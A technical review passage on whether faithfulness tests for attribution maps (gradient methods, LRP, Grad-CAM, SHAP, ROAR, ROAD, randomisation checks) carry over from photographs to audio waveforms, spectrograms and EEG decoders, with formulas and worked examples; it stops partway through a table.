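# Whether attribution faithfulness transfers across waveform audio, spectrogram and EEG inputs

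## Attribution maps, faithfulness tests and the three kinds of signal

An attribution map scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it mattered to the output. The map is faithful if its scores match what the network relied on, and researchers developed most tests of faithfulness on photographs. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested deconvolution, an early attribution method, on three collections of photographs and found it clearly better than chance. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, tested it on networks that read EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded from the scalp, and found it no better than random maps in most conditions. The two studies also used different networks and tests, so the change of signal may not be the whole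 reason for the different results. Still, anyone who wants to explain a network that reads EEG or sound needs to know whether a method's success on images is any evidence that it will be faithful there.

A neural decoder usually means a model that reads information out of brain activity, such as which movement a person is imagining. Here the term also covers neural networks that label recorded sound, for example with the name of a spoken digit. The inputs to all these networks differ a good deal from photographs.

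### Sound and EEG as arrays

A network receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A waveform, the raw form of a sound recording, is a row of numbers called samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Much speech work uses 16,000 samples a second, so a one-second spoken digit is a row of 16,000 numbers oscillating around zero, each of which means little without its neighbours.

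Many audio networks read a spectrogram instead, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The short-time Fourier transform produces it. The waveform $x$ goes through in short overlapping frames, a window function $w$ fades each frame out at its edges, and the transform measures how strongly each frequency is present in the frame:

$$X[m,k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n+mH]\,w[n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$$

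Here $N$ is the number of samples in a frame, $H$ is the step between the starts of consecutive frames, $m$ is the frame index and $k$ is the frequency index. Each $X[m,k]$ is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase (the oscillation's position in its cycle). A magnitude spectrogram keeps the magnitude, $|X[m,k]|$, and drops the phase. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) uses magnitude spectrograms as input to a network that detects abnormal machine sounds.

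With typical settings of $N=1{,}024$ and $H=512$, one second of speech sampled at 16,000 Hz becomes a grid of 513 frequencies by 30 frames. The frequencies are about 16 Hz apart and the frames 32 milliseconds apart. A longer frame would separate the frequencies more finely but blur the timing. The grid looks like a picture, and audio researchers have freely applied image methods to it, though its axes are time and frequency rather than two directions in space.

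EEG is recorded as an array of electrodes by time. Each row is the voltage at one electrode, and adjacent rows need not come from neighbouring electrodes on the head. A row also does not correspond to one place in the brain, because electrical activity spreads through the head (volume conduction) and every electrode records a mixture of sources.

Motor imagery is one of three EEG tasks that recur in the literature on faithfulness. People imagine moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue, and a decoder classifies the imagined movement. Imagining a movement weakens an 8 to 13 Hz rhythm over the area of the cortex that controls that body part. Cui and colleagues used a public set of recordings from nine people with 22 electrodes. They took about two seconds after each cue at 128 samples a second, so each trial is a 22 by 254 array, or 5,588 numbers.

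The error-related task comes from a speller that picks letters on a screen by reading the user's brain activity. When the speller shows the wrong letter, the user's EEG dips about 250 milliseconds later, and the decoder uses such responses to tell errors from correct choices. Cui and colleagues' arrays for this task measure 32 by 200. In the steady-state visual task, the person looks at a light flickering at a fixed rate, and their EEG oscillates at that rate and its multiples. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, use all three tasks, which is useful because the motor rhythm has no fixed timing, the error response arrives at a known delay, and the flicker response occurs at a known frequency.

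The same input array can be divided into different feature units, which are the pieces that a researcher scores or masks as a whole. A unit may be a single sample, a time window, a time-frequency bin, a frequency band or an electrode. Cui and colleagues, for instance, average their scores over time to get one number per electrode, which they can draw as a map of the scalp. Hsieh and colleagues test EEG maps separately by electrode, by time window and by frequency. One decoder can therefore have several maps, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

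### Attribution methods

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $c$ on input $x$, and $R_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$. The plainest choice is the gradient:

$$R_i=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how much the class score would change if a feature changed by a tiny amount. Many users keep only its absolute value, and "saliency map" often refers to that version. Attributions are signed if they keep the direction of the effect and unsigned if they keep only its size. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives one reason the sign can be a nuisance on photographs. A classifier of balls has to recognise both a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one, but the gradient has opposite signs in the two pictures.

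Sensitivity to a small change is not the same thing as contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments. Suppose that capital after ten years is $C=1.05x_1+10x_2$, and that someone has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But $105,000 of the final capital came from the first and only $10,000 from the second. The method called gradient × input gives these larger figures:

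$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives any feature with the value zero a score of zero, as Smilkov and colleagues note. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

Both methods also go wrong where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with a single input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the common unit that passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

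$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The baseline is meant to represent the absence of a signal. For photographs it is usually a black image. Buck and colleagues use an all-zero spectrogram, and Cui and colleagues use an all-zero EEG array.

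Gradient maps tend to look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply between inputs that a person could not tell apart, and proposed averaging it over noisy copies of the input. With $g_i$ for the gradient and $\varepsilon_j$ for random Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad is

$$R_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_i(x+\varepsilon_j)$$

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) compares SmoothGrad with two related methods, both unsigned. SmoothGrad-squared averages $g_i^2$ instead of $g_i$ over the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of $g_i$. Because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, SmoothGrad-squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad.

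Other methods change the backward pass through the network. Deconvolution proceeds much like the gradient but throws away every negative signal at a ReLU unit. Guided backpropagation does that too, and also blocks the signal at units that were off when the input went through. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and shares it out, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. If unit $i$ sent $z_{ij}$ (its activation times the connecting weight) to unit $j$ in the next layer, then

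$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

with a small constant in the denominator to keep it away from zero. DeepLIFT works in the same way on differences, putting $z_{ij}-\bar z_{ij}$ in place of $z_{ij}$, where $\bar z_{ij}$ is the value for a baseline input.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the standard form of LRP is identical to gradient × input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. If the network also has no additive bias terms, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline is identical to both. For this reason, Cui and colleagues don't report a separate LRP result for one of their two EEG decoders. When several of these methods agree on such a network, the agreement may follow from their formulas and not be independent evidence for the attribution.

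Class activation maps begin from the inside of a convolutional network, whose last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each responding to some learned pattern. The method of *Grad-CAM* (2016) weights every grid by its average gradient and adds them up:

$$w_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The map is coarse, since it has the resolution of the small grids. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) replaces the equal weight $1/Z$ by a separate weight for every cell, and Smooth Grad-CAM++ adds averaging over noisy copies. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, the weights come from the class scores of forward passes, with no gradient at all.

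Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It sets a feature, usually a patch or a time window, to zero and records the drop in the score, $R_i=S_c(x)-S_c(x_{[x_i=0]})$. The result depends on the patch size. On a photograph that Ancona and colleagues used, only the larger patches highlighted the main subject.

LIME and SHAP likewise treat the network as something to query. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that both fit one template, a simple additive model of the network around a single input:

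$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_jz'_j$$

Each $z'_j$ is 1 if feature unit $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight $\phi_j$ is its attribution. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) contrasts LIME, which gets the weights by linear regression on altered copies of the input, with SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched from its baseline to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. With 16,000 audio samples there are too many orders to evaluate, so practical versions approximate the values or use larger feature units.

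Mathematics alone does not determine which of these methods to prefer, so the choice has to rest on experiments. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. They concede that preferring one method's answer is "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the value that limits the output, while the Shapley calculation gives each feature half. Both sets of attributions correctly sum to the output of 1.

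### The masking test

The most common experiment is based on the expectation that removing input the network relies on should reduce its performance more than removing input it doesn't use. Samek and colleagues set out the general version for photographs.

1. Rank the feature units of each input by their attribution scores.
2. Mask the top few per cent. The masking operator is the rule for what goes in their place: zeros, values interpolated from the surroundings, noise, or adversarial values, which someone has computed to push the network towards a mistake.
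3. Run the network again on the masked inputs and record its accuracy. Then mask a larger share and repeat.
4. Plot accuracy against the share masked. This is the MoRF curve, for "most relevant first". Going through the ranking from the bottom gives the LeRF curve, "least relevant first".

If an attribution map is faithful, the MoRF (most relevant first) curve falls early and the LeRF (least relevant first) curve stays high. Samek and colleagues replaced up to 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, with random values and tracked the class score rather than accuracy. Later work introduced the LeRF order.

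Hsieh and colleagues turn the two curves into three numbers. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on intact inputs, $A_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy with everything masked, and $A^M_k$ and $A^L_k$ the accuracies at masking step $k$ of $K$ in the MoRF and LeRF orders. Then

$$\mathrm{AOC}=\frac1K\sum_{k}\frac{A_0-A^M_k}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}}\qquad \mathrm{AUC}=\frac1K\sum_{k}\frac{A^L_k-A_{\text{all}}}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}}$$

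$$\mathrm{ABC}=\frac1K\sum_{k}\frac{A^L_k-A^M_k}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}}$$

AOC, the area over the MoRF curve, is large when masking the top-ranked features greatly lowers the model's score. AUC, the area under the LeRF curve, is large when masking the bottom-ranked features barely lowers it. ABC is the area between the two curves, so $\mathrm{ABC}=\mathrm{AOC}+\mathrm{AUC}-1$.

A hypothetical four-class motor-imagery decoder classifies 85% of intact trials correctly. When every electrode is masked, its accuracy falls to 25%, the chance level.

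| Share masked | Accuracy, MoRF | Accuracy, LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The denominator is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. The MoRF losses are 0.30, 0.48 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.45, so AOC is 0.75. The LeRF accuracies are 0.57, 0.48 and 0.39 above chance, with a mean of 0.48, so AUC is 0.80. The gaps between the curves average 0.33, so ABC is 0.55, which equals AOC + AUC − 1.

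If the same decoder is given a random map, both orders remove a random selection, so the two curves coincide, say at 0.67, 0.52 and 0.40. AOC is then 0.53, which might look respectable on its own, but ABC is zero. This makes ABC the most useful of the three for comparing methods, and it is why every such test should include a random map. If the random map's ABC is well away from zero, something other than the ranking is moving the curves, and the masking operator is the first thing to check.

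Hsieh and colleagues report an AUC for which larger values are better. Cui and colleagues also report an area under a curve, but smaller values are better for theirs because it lies under a most-relevant-first curve of the class probability.

Two other tests are common. Cui and colleagues mask short, random stretches of EEG and measure how well the sum of the attribution scores in each stretch correlates with the change in output. The correlation would be 1 for a perfect map. Hooker and colleagues mask the top-ranked pixels throughout the training and test data, then train a new network on the masked training data so that masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it.

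A good average score is also weak evidence that any one map is faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) distinguish the faithfulness of a method, which they call fidelity, from that of an individual explanation. Someone who wants to know why a decoder misread one trial needs the map for that trial to be faithful.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliability

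A map is plausible if it matches what a human expert expects to see, whether or not the network used it. Samek and colleagues stress that a heatmap shows how the classifier decides, which need not match human intuition. A network may recognise an object by its surroundings, or a handwritten 3 by the missing stroke on its left. Conversely, a map can look plausible without reflecting the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods produce maps that depend on neither the trained network nor the process that generated the data. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network but can look like an explanation.

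The distinction is pressing for EEG because few people can look at a trial and see what should matter. In the speller recordings, Cui and colleagues found many trials whose maps marked eye blinks as evidence that the speller had chosen correctly. They suggest that people stare hard at the screen and then blink with relief. An expert looking for brain activity would find such a map implausible, yet it may accurately describe a decoder that has learned to rely on blinks.

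The same study includes two maps, from different decoders, with patterns too similar to tell apart by eye. In one map, the scores correlated with the changes in output at 0.74 to 0.89. In the other, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.59, and deleting the highest-ranked electrode raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.6 to 0.98.

Reliability is another separate property. A method is reliable if it gives the same map when the measurement is repeated, for example on a network retrained from new random weights. Tomsett and colleagues take the idea from psychological testing and apply it to the tests of maps rather than to the maps. They ask whether a faithfulness score ranks methods in the same order from one image to the next, and whether different scores agree. They exclude simple repetition because a deterministic method on a fixed network returns the same map every time.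 Repetition is informative for EEG decoders, since researchers routinely train the same design several times. Hsieh and colleagues use five random seeds, and Cui and colleagues use ten runs.

Tomsett and colleagues also adopt the rule that a valid measure must be reliable, but a reliable one need not be valid. An edge detector shows that attribution maps can be reliable without being valid, since it gives the same map for every retrained network and is faithful to none of them. Requiring valid maps to be reliable needs more caution, because two training runs can produce equally accurate decoders that rely on different electrodes, and faithful maps of those decoders should differ.

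## What was found on images, and what transfer would mean

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests to detect attribution methods whose maps, like an edge detector's output, do not depend on the network they are supposed to explain. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a new network on the training images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

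They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. In the label test its maps did change, but they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

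For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the pixel scores. When they ranked pixels by absolute score, the maps from the randomised network still resembled the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible even after they had randomised several blocks. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradient is meaningless.

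Later work has weakened the conclusions that can be drawn from passing or failing the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a digit image contains nothing but the digit, so a random network and a trained one might both highlight it for good reason. They built tasks without this problem, including one where the network sees two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. On this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's maps highlighted the correct photograph.

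Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise easily passes the randomization test, because two noise maps never resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of why they pass. A faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random, since the intact lower layers still ignore the same parts of the image. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation did well on this test even though it is among the worst methods on the randomization test with the same kind of data.

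### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy loss in a masking test comes from lost information. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained only on unmasked images fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, while one trained on masked images reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's loss therefore came from being tested on a kind of image it wasn't trained on.

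Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), applies this lesson to attribution maps. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in three photograph collections, using 18 variants of attribution methods to choose the pixels, and trained five networks on each resulting data set. Masking guided by a good map should lower accuracy after retraining faster than random masking does. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random masking, and usually worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin on all three collections. Squaring without averaging gave only a small improvement.

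A constructed example shows why they trusted the retrained scores more. Only 4 of its 16 features carry information, and the worst possible ranking puts those 4 last. Without retraining, masking features in this order lowered accuracy quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features (75%) had been masked and masking reached the informative ones.

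Retraining takes computing time, and it also means testing a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one. A faithful map marks that one, but after we remove that feature, the new network can learn to use the other, and accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend looking at many masking levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once all redundant copies are gone.

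SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad also may not have won by being more faithful. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of shape alone on a collection of bird photographs, using masks that contained no information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they masked a random half of the pixels, and 28% when they masked a single random rectangle of the same area.

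They then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about what the network relied on, yet Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) contains a smaller sign of the same bias. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did well in a ROAR run on CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny colour images), and another method matched it once its maps were smoothed.

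### Why masking tests disagree

Tomsett and colleagues ran their reliability checks on one CIFAR-10 network, without retraining it. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector by masking up to 100 single pixels with either the average colour or random colours. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input ranked highest with the average colour and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, doing best and gradient × input coming last.

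They suggest two causes. One is that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting those areas with an average colour removes little that the network needs. The other is the sign of the scores. In a signed map, the "least relevant" pixels are the most negative ones, which supposedly count against the predicted class. With the least relevant pixels removed first, gradient × input and SHAP did worse than random overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was less confident.

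The scores were also inconsistent from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. Its highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The edge detector raised that value because it usually came last. Without it, the highest value was 0.37. Tomsett and colleagues used a single network and task, so they present this as a demonstration that such tests can be unreliable, not as a general result.

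Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, traced much of the disagreement to the shape of the mask. For example, if a network decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, a faithful map marks the object, and masking it leaves a hole on that side. A retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position, so the accuracy doesn't fall and the faithful map scores badly.

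Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the image after masking. With $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, the relation is

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The right side combines the class information in the remaining pixel values, the class information in the mask, and a correction for any class information the mask would still add once the masked image is known. If every masked pixel has the same recognisable colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the correction is zero and the information in the mask counts in full.

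The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their remedy is to make the mask hard to see. Noisy linear interpolation fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12, and then adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all of them together. They compared how eight attribution methods ranked under different versions of the test:

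| Rankings compared | Rank correlation, fixed colour | Rank correlation, noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference, they dropped it, which cut computing time by about 99%. They call the method ROAD, for Remove And Debias. Smooth maps still tended to score better, however. Song and colleagues found that Gaussian blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

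### Distribution shift in deletion and insertion

Many image researchers use two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion blacks out pixels in MoRF order and tracks the class probability, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a black or blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a large area is good. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that the methods that score best on deletion may score worst on insertion. Both tests are still used, for example in *Learn to Rank* (2026), which also reports ROAD scores.

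Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, checked these tests with 14 attribution methods and two control maps, one random and one from an edge detector. They used five convolutional networks on each of three image collections (ImageNet, pictures of pets and chest X-rays). The random map should always rank last, but it did so in only 2 of the 15 combinations under deletion, 11 under insertion from black and 12 under insertion from a blurred image. Its average deletion score was even better than Grad-CAM's, 0.302 against 0.310.

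They blame distribution shift: a half-blackened photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may take the black region for an object. Their alternative changes every pixel by the smallest possible step, one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that raises the network's error:

$$x^*=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{255}$$

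Here $L$ is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The test starts from $x^*$ and undoes the change pixel by pixel, beginning with the pixels that the map ranks as most relevant. The probability recovers quickly if the map is good. The random map came last in all 15 cases and the edge detector second to last. SmoothGrad ranked first on all three collections and plain gradients second.

Both were among the methods that did no better than random in the experiments of Hooker and colleagues. The test itself may explain part of the reversal. For so small an adversarial change, undoing it at pixel $i$ lowers the loss by roughly $\varepsilon\,|\partial L/\partial x_i|$, so a map of gradient sizes is close to the ideal ranking by construction. This favors gradients over methods such as Grad-CAM, though it doesn't explain SmoothGrad's lead over plain gradients.

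The choice of masking operator still matters for newer networks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. With black patches, a random map scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, so the maps looked nearly useless. When patches were instead removed from the network's internal attention computation, the same maps looked clearly informative: the random map scored 0.512, and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336. This is a modest test case, since the network was right on only 57% of the test scans.

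### Three claims about transfer

To say that the image results "transfer" to sound and EEG could mean any of three things:

1. **Ranking:** the attribution methods that rank best on images also rank best on sound and EEG.
2. **Randomisation:** the methods that pass or fail randomisation checks on images also pass or fail them on sound and EEG.
3. **Masking:** a masking test that is trustworthy on images is also trustworthy on sound and EEG.

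Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others. Guided backpropagation failed randomisation checks but still beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image. A method could therefore keep its rank on EEG but get a different randomisation result, or the reverse.

The ranking claim is hard to test because there is no single ranking for images. SmoothGrad did no better than random under ROAR but ranked first under small adversarial changes. Hsieh and colleagues also found that the top-ranked method on images changed when they changed the masking operator. A fair comparison has to run the same test with the same operator on both kinds of input.

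Even then, some disagreement is normal. Kendall's tau is 1 for two identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Nieradzik and colleagues found an average tau of 0.47 between their 15 combinations under the adversarial test, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and an average of 0.24 under deletion. A different top-ranked method on EEG would therefore prove little. It would count against the claim if, over several networks and tasks, image and EEG rankings agreed clearly less than image rankings agree with each other. The difference between deconvolution's results on photographs and on EEG is only a hint of this.

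The clearest evidence against the randomisation claim would be plain gradients or Grad-CAM giving nearly the same map before and after randomising every layer of an EEG or audio network. Guided backpropagation changing as much as plain gradients would also count against it. The comparison has to treat signs the same way on both sides and include more than one task, since Yona and Greenfeld reversed guided backpropagation's result while still using images. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it because noise also passes. Simulated EEG helps because the researcher knows which part of the signal matters.

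Only the repaired tests are candidates for the masking claim, because filling with a fixed value already fails on photographs. Noisy linear interpolation relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, and in CIFAR-10 direct neighbours correlate at 0.89 and diagonal ones at 0.82. Any of three results on EEG or sound would count against the claim: a random map with an ABC well away from zero, a second network that could easily tell the filled values from the original ones, or a fall in the agreement between MoRF and LeRF rankings from about 0.6 back to zero. High agreement alone would not establish the claim, because both orders can share a bias, as the preference for blurred maps suggests. If a test fails these checks on either kind of input, a difference between its image ranking and its EEG ranking is no evidence about the attribution methods.

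## How signal structure changes gradients, signs and masks

On photographs, changing the masking operator alone changed which attribution method ranked first. A short calculation shows why and gives some idea of what to expect when the input is a wave that swings around zero, a grid of times and frequencies, or a mixture of brain sources.

### What each masking operator favours

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the class score $S$ with respect to feature $i$. Suppose a masking operator replaces $x_i$ by $r_i$ for every feature in a set $M$. If the score is roughly linear over that distance, it changes by

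$$S(x')-S(x)\approx\sum_{i\in M}g_i\,(r_i-x_i)$$

When masked features are replaced with zeros, $r_i=0$ and the score falls by approximately the sum of $g_ix_i$ over those features, which is their total gradient × input attribution. As long as this approximation holds, no other ranking can lower the score faster, so a zero-masking test favours gradient × input regardless of the network.

With an adversarial step of size $e$, each masked feature adds about $e\,|\partial L/\partial x_i|$ to the loss $L$, as in the pixel test that favoured gradient sizes on photographs. In a two-class decoder with a single score, the loss gradient is the score gradient times a factor common to all features. The loss then rises in proportion to $e|g_i|$, and the test favours the absolute gradient. With more classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the other class scores $S_k$ also come in, weighted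 by the predicted probabilities $p_k$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The absolute gradient of the correct class $c$ alone is then close to the favoured ranking but not identical to it.

| Masking operator | Replacement for $x_i$ | First-order effect | Favoured ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | $0$ | score falls by $g_ix_i$ | gradient × input |
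| Interpolation | neighbours' average $\bar x_i$ | score falls by $g_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$ | gradient × difference from neighbours |
| Added noise, standard deviation $\sigma$ | $x_i$ plus noise | score moves up or down by about $\sigma\lvert g_i\rvert$ | absolute gradient |
| Adversarial step | $x_i\pm e$ | loss rises by about $e\lvert g_i\rvert$ | absolute gradient |

This analysis is elementary calculus and not a published theorem, but Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proved something similar and exact. They score a map $\Phi$ by how well it predicts the change in the output $f$ when a perturbation $I$ is subtracted from the input:

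$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower values are better. If the perturbation $I$ changes one feature by a vanishing amount, the best map is the gradient. If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the best map, once multiplied by the input, is occlusion. A particular random choice of feature subsets gives Shapley values. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which attribution method scores best.

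Even with the same operator, image and signal inputs affect the signs of an attribution map differently. Pixel values between 0 and 1 are never negative, so $g_ix_i$ never has the opposite sign to the gradient $g_i$. Waveform and EEG values are negative about half the time, and multiplying by the input flips the gradient's sign at those points.

### Where the linear approximation fails

Masking is rarely a small change. Hsieh and colleagues choose the size of their adversarial perturbation so that replacing every feature reduces accuracy to about chance. Where the output has levelled off, the formula wrongly predicts no change.

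Features also interact. Suppose $S=x_1x_2$ and both inputs equal 1. Each gradient is 1, so the linear formula predicts that replacing both features with zeros will lower the score by 2, but the score falls by only 1, from 1 to 0. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes gradient × input as treating the network as a linear model, whereas occlusion compares two actual outputs.

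Signals add a complication of their own, because many decoders respond to the power of a rhythm, which grows with the square of its amplitude. If $S=x^2$ and $x=3$, the gradient is 6, and the formula predicts that zeroing $x$ will lower the score by 18. The whole score is only 9. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the general rule. If multiplying the input by a positive number $a$ multiplies the score by $a^p$, then

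$$\sum_i g_ix_i=p\,S$$

Gradient × input attributions sum to $S$ for a linear score and to $2S$ for a score that measures power. If a decoder first rescales every trial to a standard amplitude, $p=0$ and the attributions sum to zero, however confident the decoder is. The attributions can still rank the features correctly even when their sum is not $S$. For example, when $S$ is a sum of squares, gradient × input doubles the true effect of every feature, which doesn't change their order.

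Integrated gradients should handle the curvature better, since it follows the score from the baseline to the input. But *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) points out that on time series, a path from a zero baseline scales all samples together, so the method never measures the effect of breaking the relations between earlier and later values. The scaled-down inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. If a decoder rescales each trial, every point on the path except zero gives the same output, so the score has no slope along the path to average.

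Finally, most masking curves plot accuracy rather than the score. A trial becomes an error only when another class scores higher than the correct one, so masking can greatly lower the score of a confident trial without changing the curve. The first-order analysis is therefore best used to judge the direction of a test's bias, not to predict its exact results.

### Why a signed ranking can score zero

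Suppose a decoder has six features with gradients 5, 3, 0.1, −0.1, −3 and −5, and the loss is scaled so that its gradients match these in size. Adversarially masking a feature raises the loss by $e$ times the size of its gradient, whatever the sign. The table gives the total rise for each of the two feature rankings.

| Features masked | Signed, MoRF | Signed, LeRF | By size, MoRF | By size, LeRF |
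|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5e$ | $5e$ | $5e$ | $0.1e$ |
| 2 | $8e$ | $8e$ | $10e$ | $0.2e$ |
| 3 | $8.1e$ | $8.1e$ | $13e$ | $3.2e$ |

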